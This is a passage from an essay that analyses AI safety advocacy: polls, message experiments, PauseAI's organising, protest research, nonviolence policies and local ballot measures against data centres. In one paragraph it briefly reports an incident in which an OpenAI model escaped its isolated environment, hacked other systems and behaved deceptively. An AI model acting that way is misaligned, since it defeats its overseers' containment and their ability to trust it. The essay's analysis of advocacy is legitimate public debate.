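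Gallup's question is better than many because it mentions a cost, but the cost is vague, and respondents didn't have to consider higher prices or losing a job. The word "maintaining" may also suggest that the country already has such rules, and Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted. In the same survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59 per cent must have given both answers, so some supporters of safety rules might change their minds if an opponent mentioned China.

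Other questions make it even easier to agree. The campaign behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* asked voters to choose between two visions of AI, and 80 per cent chose the one it favoured. That vision combined human control with privacy, protection for children and accountability for companies that cause harm, while the alternative avoided heavy rules and let markets decide. Someone who cared only about privacy would probably have chosen the favoured vision, and the campaign could count that person as a supporter of the rest.

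Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found that 64 per cent of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. The wording may have raised support, since few people like to say that they want something unproven. The polling company Public First (2025), which is separate from the super PAC network of the same name, found less enthusiasm when it asked about adopting specific policies now. Its respondents were also torn over whether anyone could slow AI down. Support for binding standards looks firmer than support for a halt. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that likely voters polled in June 2026 chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative offered.

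Depending on the question, estimates of how many people vote on AI range from 1 per cent to the 56 per cent in NBC's exit poll. When NBC asked in October for the most important issue facing the country, only 3 per cent named AI data centres, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that AI came last in a survey by the Republican polling firm Cygnal, with 1 per cent saying it had driven their vote.

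Asking about AI directly, as the exit poll did, inflates its importance. But a question that allows only one answer understates it, since a person can care a great deal about AI and still put the cost of living first. Reason points out that the two concerns overlap, because voters' main complaint about data centres is that they could raise electricity prices. All three results are also a poor guide to how many people vote on the risk of extinction, which most of those worried about a local data centre may never have considered.

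Local ballot measures are better evidence of how people vote when AI is the only issue. In November, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 measures on data centres. Mills writes that two governors, Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. A Democratic adviser took this as a sign of public pressure, though he had not seen the governors' polling. But Democrats who featured data centres prominently in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason argues that this was because Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Candidates in harder races may also have been more willing to run such advertisements.

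Opinion on data centres changed quickly. The public was evenly split in September 2025, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Fourteen months later, big majorities of voters opposed building one in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Views of AI in general have moved much more slowly, at least in Britain. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of British adults saw more risks than benefits in AI in June 2026, up from 48 per cent in October 2023. The countries and questions differ, but public opinion can evidently change within a short timeline when people have something nearby to oppose.

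Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Politicians can therefore regulate AI without much fear of voters, though they can also ignore it with little risk until more people start to vote on the issue.

### What the message experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common objection that talking about extinction draws attention away from the harms AI is already causing. In three online experiments in 2024, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read five headlines about catastrophic risk, five about present harms, five about benefits, or, as a control, none.

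Headlines about catastrophic risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently make people worry less about present harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. There was no such effect in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

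This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both, but weaker evidence about legislators, journalists and donors, who may have to choose because their time, space and money are limited.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes, in a survey of 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four messages at a time, 15 times over, and chose the ones they found most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall, but came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

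The method ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked message might persuade someone who would otherwise hear nothing. Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say. One unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the whole mental health category, and a badly written line about extinction could have pulled down the extinction category too. A compelling message also may not lead to action. In focus groups, people cared about losing their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

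Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026 and measured how willing they were to act after reading about different harms. On its index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation, but readers cannot tell from that overall figure which messages produced the signatures. If the trial kept the eight groups in the original plan, each had about 430 people. If a quarter of each group signed, the signing rates for two equally effective messages would differ by six percentage points or more about one time in twenty. Eight groups allow 28 comparisons, so one or two gaps of that size could easily appear by chance.

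The research firm Engagious instead combined several risks in one script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August in which people recorded their reactions as they listened. The July script began with present harms and then cited warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

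In August Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that a real event had made catastrophe believable. But the firm had also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it did not assign people to the two versions at random. The incident may have helped, but we can't tell from these groups by how much.

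Some studies asked people for their views before and after they heard the argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. It rose by about 12 points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before the talk. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

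The audience had chosen to attend, and 93 per cent already thought extinction risk should be a global priority. There was no control group, the second survey came straight after the talk, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. Wilson reports a larger reaction in a pilot experiment, where 79 per cent of people said they were more concerned after about three minutes of reading. However, asking people whether alarming material has alarmed them encourages them to say yes, and self-reported change is less reliable than measuring concern before and after.

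All these studies of AI risk provide little evidence about what people do weeks later. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition among their outcomes, but their main published results concern beliefs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade nearly 15,000 people on a range of subjects. The chatbots raised the share who signed real petitions by as much as 19.7 percentage points. The researchers warn that results about attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. A campaigner could learn more by randomly assigning messages, contacting the same people a month later and counting how many had written to their representative.

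### The book, the statement and the videos

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, previously known mainly for technical research, announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication first. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book the following year. A book gives readers time to consider a long argument, and it gives its authors a reason to appear on podcasts and at events like the one at Harvard. But people who buy a book with that title are often interested already. The Harvard survey is some evidence of this, since the audience's median estimate before the talk was 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey with slightly different wording.

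Campaigners who want to compare a talk with a video can calculate what each minute of attention costs. About 180 people came to the Harvard event, which lasted roughly 61 minutes, so it produced about 11,000 minutes of attention if everyone listened throughout. Suppose it cost $5,500 in travel, staff time and room hire. Each minute then cost 50 cents. A video that cost $50,000 and held 500,000 viewers for four minutes each would cost 2.5 cents a minute, a twentieth as much. (The event's attendance and length are published, but both costs and the video's audience are invented.)

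The cheaper minutes may still be worth less. At Harvard, 29 of the 89 people who answered both surveys raised their estimate of the risk. If the same proportion of the whole audience did so, the talk changed about 59 minds at $94 each. The video would have to change about 530 minds to match that cost, or roughly one viewer in 940. Counting minutes doesn't show how hard that would be. It also treats every listener alike, whether a Senate staff member or a child in another country, and leaves out whether they had already heard the argument and what they did next.

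The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence got much of its publicity from the fame of its signatories, and it probably cost little apart from the staff time needed to recruit them. But the statement is hard to connect to any particular law. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed their ban eleven months later, in a month when much else was drawing attention to the subject.

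Earlier statements also got more press coverage than public engagement. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at internet searches after the institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction two months later. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Searches are a crude measure, because an open letter can influence a minister without prompting the public to search online. But they suggest that neither letter made many people curious about new laws.

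The institute has also spent millions on paid media. Advertising is easier to evaluate than a book or a statement, because the buyer can show ads in randomly chosen towns, then compare how many people contact their legislators there and in other towns. Without such a comparison, views and clicks measure only how many people the ads reached.

Campaigners who use video increasingly work through people who already have an audience. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Frame Fellowship event in Berkeley where creators who usually made videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on explaining that AI could wipe out humanity. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, was one of the speakers.

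There is a good case for this approach. As Trippenbach and colleagues note, research going back to the 1940s has found that people often take their political views from opinion leaders in their own communities. A viewer who trusts a creator's taste in novels may be more willing to listen to that creator on AI than to an unfamiliar researcher. But campaigners lose some control, because a creator who needs views has a reason to exaggerate. A video that frightens people without suggesting anything they can do may also only make them feel helpless.

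### Extinction or nearer harms first?

The dispute over whether to emphasise extinction or present harms is older than most of these campaigns. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, describes similar complaints in *The Washington Post*. Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public, but they don't show which subject is better at getting people to act.

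Messages about nearer harms mostly did better in the tests. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. All three are plausible, but the survey measured only which messages people preferred, so it can't confirm any of them. The ballot measures on data centres are further evidence that people act on what they can see.

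Some evidence also supports leading with extinction. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, "replacement" and "extinction" were among the top reasons people gave for not developing advanced AI. The poll asked for reasons against the technology, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues wanted messages that would make people act, so both results can be right. ControlAI also persuaded more than 100 British politicians to sign a statement that mentioned extinction. But a politician in a private meeting can ask questions for half an hour, so the same message may not work as well in an advertisement that people scroll past.

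Campaigners may also worry that a movement formed around electricity bills and water might get a data centre moved to the next county without changing what the company trains there. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a PauseAI organiser estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. The group still tries to focus its core message to politicians and journalists on extinction.

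Campaigners who expect everyone to die but talk only about jobs may also look manipulative when people find out what they believe. Engagious' script avoids this by starting with present harms and reaching catastrophe a few minutes later. The climate movement similarly linked traffic pollution to long-term warming, and Transformer suggests AI safety groups could learn from that example.

The choice should depend mainly on what the campaign wants. Participants in the July focus groups supported all six measures that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The August script's proposals included government testing, incident reporting and a "kill switch". A group asking for those can probably talk to the public about children and jobs, and raise extinction only in its meetings with legislators. A group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence will find it much harder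 to avoid talking about extinction, because job losses and electricity bills have less drastic remedies, such as retraining or a different electricity tariff.

### Dates that pass

Naming a year makes a warning more urgent, but the warning will look wrong if that year passes without the predicted event. If a campaign presents a forecaster's median date as a deadline, this will happen half the time, even if the forecast was as good as it could be.

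The AI Futures Project could answer its bad headlines by publishing the history of its forecasts. A campaign that has put a year on posters will find this harder, because few people who saw the posters will read the correction. Other groups' reputations may suffer too, since most newspaper readers do not distinguish one AI safety organisation from another. If 2031 begins without a catastrophe, opponents will be able to quote Jacob Coxon's warning about the end of the decade to discredit people who never gave that warning.

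A very early date can also make a message less believable when people first hear it. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest, without having tested it on readers, that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to many people because they don't intuitively grasp exponential growth. None of the experiments above compared a dated warning with an undated one.

Campaigners can convey some of the urgency without risking a failed prediction by talking about events that have already happened, as Engagious did, or by tying their request to a capability instead of a year. The demand "No company should let AI design its successor without independent checks" works as well in 2035 as in 2027. An honest probability, such as a one in three chance by 2030, is safer than a firm prediction but harder to use in a slogan.

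### When a warning sounds like an advertisement

Anyone who warns that AI could overpower humanity also tells investors and governments that it will be extremely powerful. Hoes and Gilardi note the common criticism that such warnings suit technology companies. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes an argument that wealthy countries' emphasis on existential risk encourages investment in the digital economy, to the detriment of poorer countries.

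The fear has some historical support. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in 2023 that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, partly by getting people interested and helping DeepMind get funding. Altman may have said this partly because he enjoyed crediting one of his fiercest critics, but it is easy to believe that warnings about a neglected technology led some readers to build it.

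The effect on investors probably depends on what the speaker asks for. Investors may like to hear that a product is powerful, but they have less reason to welcome a delay in selling it. In September 2026, AI-related shares fell after the leaders of several large AI companies called for slower development. That was one episode, and the calls came from the companies themselves, so activists might not have the same effect.

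Governments may respond differently because they also worry about rivals. Some conservative men in Engagious' focus groups feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. A campaigner who says that whoever builds superintelligence will rule the world gives every government a reason to build it first. A safer approach is to say that nobody could control it and to propose an agreement that also covers China.

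One more warning would probably attract less investment now than in 2010, when few investors had thought about human-level AI. At the end of 2026, investors had just bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares.

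## Organising supporters, protests and alliances

Groups such as PauseAI try to turn worry about AI into political pressure by meeting people in person, teaching them how to campaign and asking them to take repeated action.

New volunteers often find the work discouraging. One PauseAI volunteer in Australia spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician. At the resulting meeting, a staff member said that frontier AI was another department's responsibility and that no constituent had ever raised AI before. The Australian chapter now shares sample emails, compares the replies and can send an experienced volunteer to a newcomer's first meeting. Contact from one person may have more influence when hardly anyone else is writing. In Tasmania, one letter from a volunteer led an MP to offer a meeting.

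### How PauseAI builds a network

PauseAI wants its organisers to train more organisers, so that it can grow faster than it can hire. In Germany, a full-time volunteer travels to a city where somebody wants to start a group, helps them hand out leaflets and runs the first event with them. The new group then joins a monthly call with the other groups, and the national chapter tries to keep it running if its leader leaves.

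Some evidence supports recruiting through friendships. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Nearly all the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went had more friends taking part and more experience of organising than those who dropped out.

Each national chapter runs its own campaigns but must adopt PauseAI's mission, public positions and code of conduct. The central organisation can withdraw a chapter's right to use the PauseAI name. It also asks local groups to pass important press requests upwards.

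PauseAI says it has done all this on less than $600,000 since 2023, with a presence in more than 15 countries and thousands of supporters and volunteers. Spread evenly, that is at most about $13,000 per country per year. The rival AI networks spent about 45 times PauseAI's total on one Manhattan primary. PauseAI's spending is low because much of its work is unpaid, and the small budget has left the organisation fragile. In June 2026 it said its money would run out in October, though a later donation was expected to keep it going for another two months. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, was more than 80 per cent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement within two years. He was asking for money at the time, and PauseAI has not yet done anything on a scale that would test his prediction.

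Some of PauseAI's results are easy to check, such as an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind that 60 policymakers signed. Others depend on its own account. It describes a march of 300 people in London in February 2026, which it ran with several other organisations, as the largest AI safety protest to date. It also says that people who came to the assembly afterwards because they were concerned about present harms ended up supporting a pause of their own accord. An attendee disputes this, saying that people at each table listed their worries, nobody seemed to change their mind, and the organisers had already agreed, before the march, to demand a pause.

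PauseAI also reports that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. PauseAI concludes that politicians need the support of organised voters before they can act. That may well be true of her, but asking for more public support is also a polite way to avoid making a commitment.

Only a handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023, so a turnout of 300 is real growth. But even at the growth rate PauseAI UK has claimed, a march in London would not reach 10,000 people until early 2029. PauseAI's federation has no chapters in the United States or China, where companies build the most capable AI. Its Australian organisers argue that allied and non-aligned governments can press both countries to sign a treaty. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, is more direct. One of its staff says its priority is getting volunteers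 to visit congressional offices in their home districts.

### Does protest change votes and laws?

The effects of protests are hard to measure because people tend to protest where opinion is already changing. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used the weather to address this problem. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement opposed to the federal government's response to the financial crisis, held rallies in 542 American counties. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part. Fewer people turn out in the rain, and after accounting for how often it rains in a place, rain on a particular day should be unrelated to local politics. The study could therefore compare places where it rained that day with similar places that stayed dry.

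The Republican share of the vote in 2010 was 1.9 percentage points higher where the share of the population protesting was 0.1 points higher. Sitting members of Congress voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts, and Democrats were more likely to retire if it had not rained on the day of the rally. As a check, the researchers tested rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008 and found none with as large a combined effect.

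The rallies seem to have worked mainly by changing the people who attended. Madestam and colleagues found no decline over time in the difference between districts where it rained on the day of the rallies and districts where it stayed dry. If politicians had simply treated crowds as a sign of local opinion, that difference should have shrunk as better information arrived. The researchers think people who met at the rallies went on to form local groups, which recruited volunteers and raised money until the election.

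The Tea Party rallies took place only nineteen months before the election, which is encouraging for anyone with short timelines. The scale is less encouraging, because 0.1 per cent of a House district of about 760,000 people is 760 protesters, while PauseAI's 300 marchers were about 0.003 per cent of London's population. If the American result applied proportionally in London, they would have moved the vote there by about 0.06 percentage points. The Tea Party also had the support of established national organisations and a major party that already shared most of its aims, whereas neither major American party has adopted a pause as policy.

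The effect of a protest also depends on its tactics. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 per cent. Using rainfall again, Wasow estimated that violent protests caused a 1.5 to 7.9 per cent shift towards Republicans among white voters in 1968, perhaps enough to decide the election.

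News coverage explains much of the difference. Civil rights leaders often held protests in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. Reporters wrote about rights when the police attacked peaceful marchers, but about order when protesters used violence. Public attention could be brief. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent in mid-1963, then fell almost as fast.

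AI protesters can't count on similar coverage, because few people expect the police to attack a small crowd outside an office. The political scientist Ryan Enos also warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial politics were very different in the 1960s and that the riots of that decade were far more destructive than recent unrest. The finding about violence probably applies to AI protests better than the exact numbers do, because a small movement has few other events to draw news coverage away from a violent one.

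A group that breaks the law might help more moderate groups. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in two online experiments, published in 2022, with about 2,800 people. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and some also read about a radical one. When the radicals used tactics such as damaging property, people saw the moderates as less extreme and supported them more. Radicals who only made bigger demands did not have this effect.

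Transformer reports that Insulate Britain's roadblocks were unpopular, but that Social Change Lab credits them with drawing attention to home insulation, after which moderate groups won policy changes. Moderate groups benefit only if people can tell them apart from the disruptive ones. This was easy in the experiments but is much harder with PauseAI and Stop AI, which have similar names and whose early members knew one another.

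### The case against a popular movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argued that AI safety is a bad subject for mass politics. His first objection is that the movement's demands have to keep changing. A movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4 would already have been out of date. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Supporters of AI safety have no comparable measure of whether the risk has fallen, so a change of demand may look like a betrayal.

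He expects such a movement to drift towards whatever its members already cared about, such as hostility to technology companies. Politicians could then satisfy members with rules that do little for safety.

Leicht also thinks organised campaigning could make genuine public concern look fake. A legislator pays attention to 5,000 angry voters because there are probably many more like them. If opponents can show that AI safety donors paid to organise those 5,000, the legislator has less reason to think that many others feel the same way. He points to the defeat of the federal moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, when its supporters had no good answer to opposition that looked spontaneous.

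His last objection is that protests could damage private access. Most people know little about AI safety, so he fears they will judge researchers and policy experts by the worst behaviour of protesters. PauseAI's experience gives this fear some support. One critic in the field objects so strongly to what Holly Elmore of PauseAI US writes about individuals online that he will not fund PauseAI Global either while it shares the PauseAI name.

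PauseAI replies that a public movement about AI is coming anyway, and that without PauseAI it would probably be angrier and less focused on catastrophe. It avoids constantly changing its policy by making one simple demand, for a pause under a binding treaty, and leaving the details to policy organisations. It says it is non-partisan and relies on its charter and its control of the name to stop chapters from drifting.

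Events since 2025 support the claim that a movement was coming. Groups such as Irreplaceable and campaigns against data centres grew without waiting for AI safety funders' approval. Events also support Leicht's argument, because most of this activism focused on issues other than AI safety groups' main concerns. His fear about access looks exaggerated so far. In September 2026, after a year of protests and a widely reported attack on an AI executive's home, senators were still accepting letters from safety groups and hearing their witnesses.

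PauseAI's simple demand leaves the details to be settled later. If governments ever negotiate a pause, somebody will have to decide which models it covers, and the movement may split over that decision. Companies could also turn the pressure for a pause to their advantage. One critic imagines them setting up an industry body, winning it an exemption for "safety research" and using the rules to shut out rivals. Some historians say American railways did something similar with the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress had created to regulate them.

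PauseAI's organisers say their members are alert to this. When an Australian volunteer proposed guidelines for ethical investment, a representative of another chapter, who had worked on climate campaigns, warned within minutes that companies could use them for greenwashing. Volunteers may catch an obvious trick like that, but they are less likely to spot a bad exemption in a treaty's annex, so they would need lawyers and policy experts they trust.

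Leicht would prefer narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as artists or workers. His model is Encode, which combined its identity as a youth organisation with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups would suit campaigns for modest laws. They seem less likely, even together, to produce public pressure for an international halt, because no single group of workers or parents has a special reason to demand one.

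### Keeping violence out

On Friday 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after it received information that a former Stop AI member wanted to hurt its staff. WIRED reports that the company also told employees to remove their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with its logo.

The man was one of Stop AI's founders. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member earlier that week for refusing him access to the group's funds, and had made statements renouncing nonviolence. The group expelled him and told the police about its concerns. When members later found his home unlocked and empty, they warned the security teams of the major AI companies. He was still missing in April 2026, according to Goldman.

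Stop AI was right to warn the police and the companies, but wrong to tell the missing man later in its statement that "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win". At least one reader thought this badly misjudged on a day when hundreds of people were afraid of him.

PauseAI US says its volunteers sign an agreement to obey the law and remain nonviolent. At protests, it says, organisers check every sign and turn away any that could suggest violence, including pictures of blood, and one volunteer makes sure the crowd does not block the pavement. PauseAI's international body counts damage to property as violence. Stop AI accepts some lawbreaking, such as blocking doors, but not violence.

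These rules cover members and organised events but have less influence over people loosely connected to a group. On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. The 20-year-old police arrested had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. PauseAI says none of them explicitly called for violence. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Members told him it would, and he stopped posting.

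Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both groups, told Goldman that telling anxious young people that extinction is near can radicalise them even if nobody suggests violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing campaigners for regulation with violent extremists, and argued that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* adds that decades of frightening climate warnings did not lead to the violence against oil executives that one might have expected. There are too few cases to tell who is right. Stop AI's Valerie Sizemore says peaceful organising gives frightened people something else to do.

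Besides banning violence, a group can train moderators to recognise people in distress and decide in advance who will call the police. It should also be strict about its spokespeople. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him as director of public engagement, when clips emerged of him talking about burning down AI labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the labs down.

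### Allies with other worries

Sherman now runs a non-profit that tries to explain extinction risk to ordinary people. He would begin with their everyday worries about AI and bring up extinction later. He imagines, for example, a family in Ohio in which the father worries about AI at work, a teenager spends hours on ChatGPT and a developer is building a data centre behind the school. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with people who have their own power, such as workers and voters.

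Each possible ally cares about a different part of the problem:

- Unions want to protect jobs and pay. They can bring thousands of organised members, but an employer might satisfy them with retraining or a share of the profits. A coalition in Pittsburgh that wants an international AI treaty has already recruited two unions with about 1,000 members each.
- Parents and child safety groups are persuasive witnesses and appeal to both parties. Age limits on chatbots might be enough for many of them.
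- Opponents of surveillance share the fear that AI will concentrate power. They may also distrust the monitoring of chips and data centres that an international pause would require.
- People fighting data centres have an immediate reason to act. Many of them would be content to see the building go elsewhere.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement holds together because its very different groups share one goal, to slow and reverse warming. AI campaigners don't yet have a shared goal like this. PauseAI US deals with this by welcoming people whatever their reason for worrying, provided they accept its proposed solutions. Requiring agreement on solutions seems a sensible minimum. Allies can support independent audits without believing that AI could cause human extinction, but they need a shared demand so that legislators have a proposal to vote for.

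### What the ballot measures tested

Local campaigns against data centres became a large movement within months. In April 2026 Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by about two to one to restrict future projects. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes the vote as the first of its kind. Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, then banned data centres with 88 per cent of the vote, according to *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* (Fox Business). By November there were 41 measures, including 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Opponents of data centres lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

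| What voters decided | Example | Likely effect on a frontier company |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | Granville and Piqua, Ohio | It builds somewhere else |
| Ban large ones | Sunbury and Defiance, Ohio (more than 25 megawatts) | It builds elsewhere, or builds smaller |
| Hold a vote on each large project | A Wisconsin community (more than $450 million) | Delay, and a campaign for every site |
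| Give advice only | Some communities in Illinois and one in New Jersey | None, unless officials follow it |

The movement's record of 40 wins out of 41 exaggerates its strength, because campaigners mostly chose where to campaign. Still, several Ohio measures passed with more than 70 per cent of the vote (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). In a Bowling Green State University poll the month before, 71 per cent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres.

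Voters' main concerns were electricity, water, noise and land. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) points to years of campaigning by Black environmental organisers over pollution and bills. The measures in the table do not directly regulate dangerous AI, since none would make a company test a model, report an incident or stop training.

Local opposition might delay dangerous AI a little by making computing power scarcer. As an invented example, suppose the industry's capacity would otherwise double in a year, and local opposition stops a tenth of the new capacity from opening. Capacity would then grow by a factor of 1.9 that year, and doubling would take about 13 months instead of 12. The actual delay may be even shorter, since companies could save their best chips for training and give customers less computing power, or build abroad.

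Bans could also make later safety rules harder to enforce. The AI Futures Project's plan for a slowdown relies on inspectors watching chips at registered sites. If limits on data centre size push companies towards many small sites or less open countries, inspectors will have more places to check and probably get less cooperation.

The strongest argument for these campaigns is that they train organisers and give politicians a reason to confront AI companies. MultiState reports that Maine's legislature passed a pause on data centre construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Her successor, Hannah Pingree, and Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, have both called for a pause. A state that controls permits could demand safety rules in exchange for them. But no governor has yet offered this, and it would be cheaper for a company to offer to pay for its own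 electricity. AI safety groups that want safety rules included would have to add them to their allies' list of demands before bargaining starts.

### Bipartisan or populist?

A bipartisan group tries to avoid saying anything that would put off either party. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that AI campaigners must avoid a partisan divide like the one over climate change "at all costs". A populist group instead sets ordinary people against billionaires and their companies. McCoy's version presents job losses and surveillance as symptoms of a few investors and executives having too much power.

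The two approaches overlap more than they seem to. Opposition to data centres is populist, but it crosses party lines. Fortune (2025) reported that the Republican senator Josh Hawley was worried about the spread of data centres, and Conserve Ohio, the group behind ten of the state's successful measures, is bipartisan. Steve Bannon's followers helped to defeat the moratorium on state laws in 2025.

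But populism makes some deals harder. A group that tells its members every AI executive is an enemy will struggle to defend a compromise with one, even when a company is calling for slower development. The issue may also become tied to one party without anyone intending it. Ruddock describes Democrats in Texas, Georgia and Michigan who campaigned prominently on data centres and won, and Republicans may start to treat criticism of AI as a Democratic cause.

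The choice probably depends on where a group wants a law passed. President Trump can veto federal bills until January 2029, so a campaign that only Democrats can support is unlikely to succeed in Washington. A populist campaign has a better chance in a state where one party holds the legislature and the governor's office. National groups could leave the populist message to local allies, although Leicht would warn that opponents will blame both for what either says.

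### Growing, stalling or captured

March attendance and mailing list size are easy to count, but they are weak evidence of whether a movement is gaining power or what it will use that power for. The signs below are more useful.

| | Growing | Stalling | Captured by another cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Many come back to act again | The same few people do everything | They turn out for data centre hearings but not for AI safety bills |
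| Local groups | They survive when a founder leaves | They close when a founder leaves | Their leaders answer to another organisation |
| Politicians | They repeat the group's main demand | They agree in private and do nothing | They offer a concession on something else, and the group calls it a victory |
| Money | It comes from more sources each year | The group is always months from closing | A donor with other aims pays for most of the staff |

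PauseAI's marches have grown, but its funding is precarious. There is also some risk that its recruits will change its focus, since many of them care more about other problems with AI than about extinction.

PauseAI will learn how serious the risk of losing allies is when a company gives one of them what they want. If a developer agrees to pay for its own power supply and half the local group stops coming to meetings, PauseAI should stop counting the people who left as supporters of a pause.
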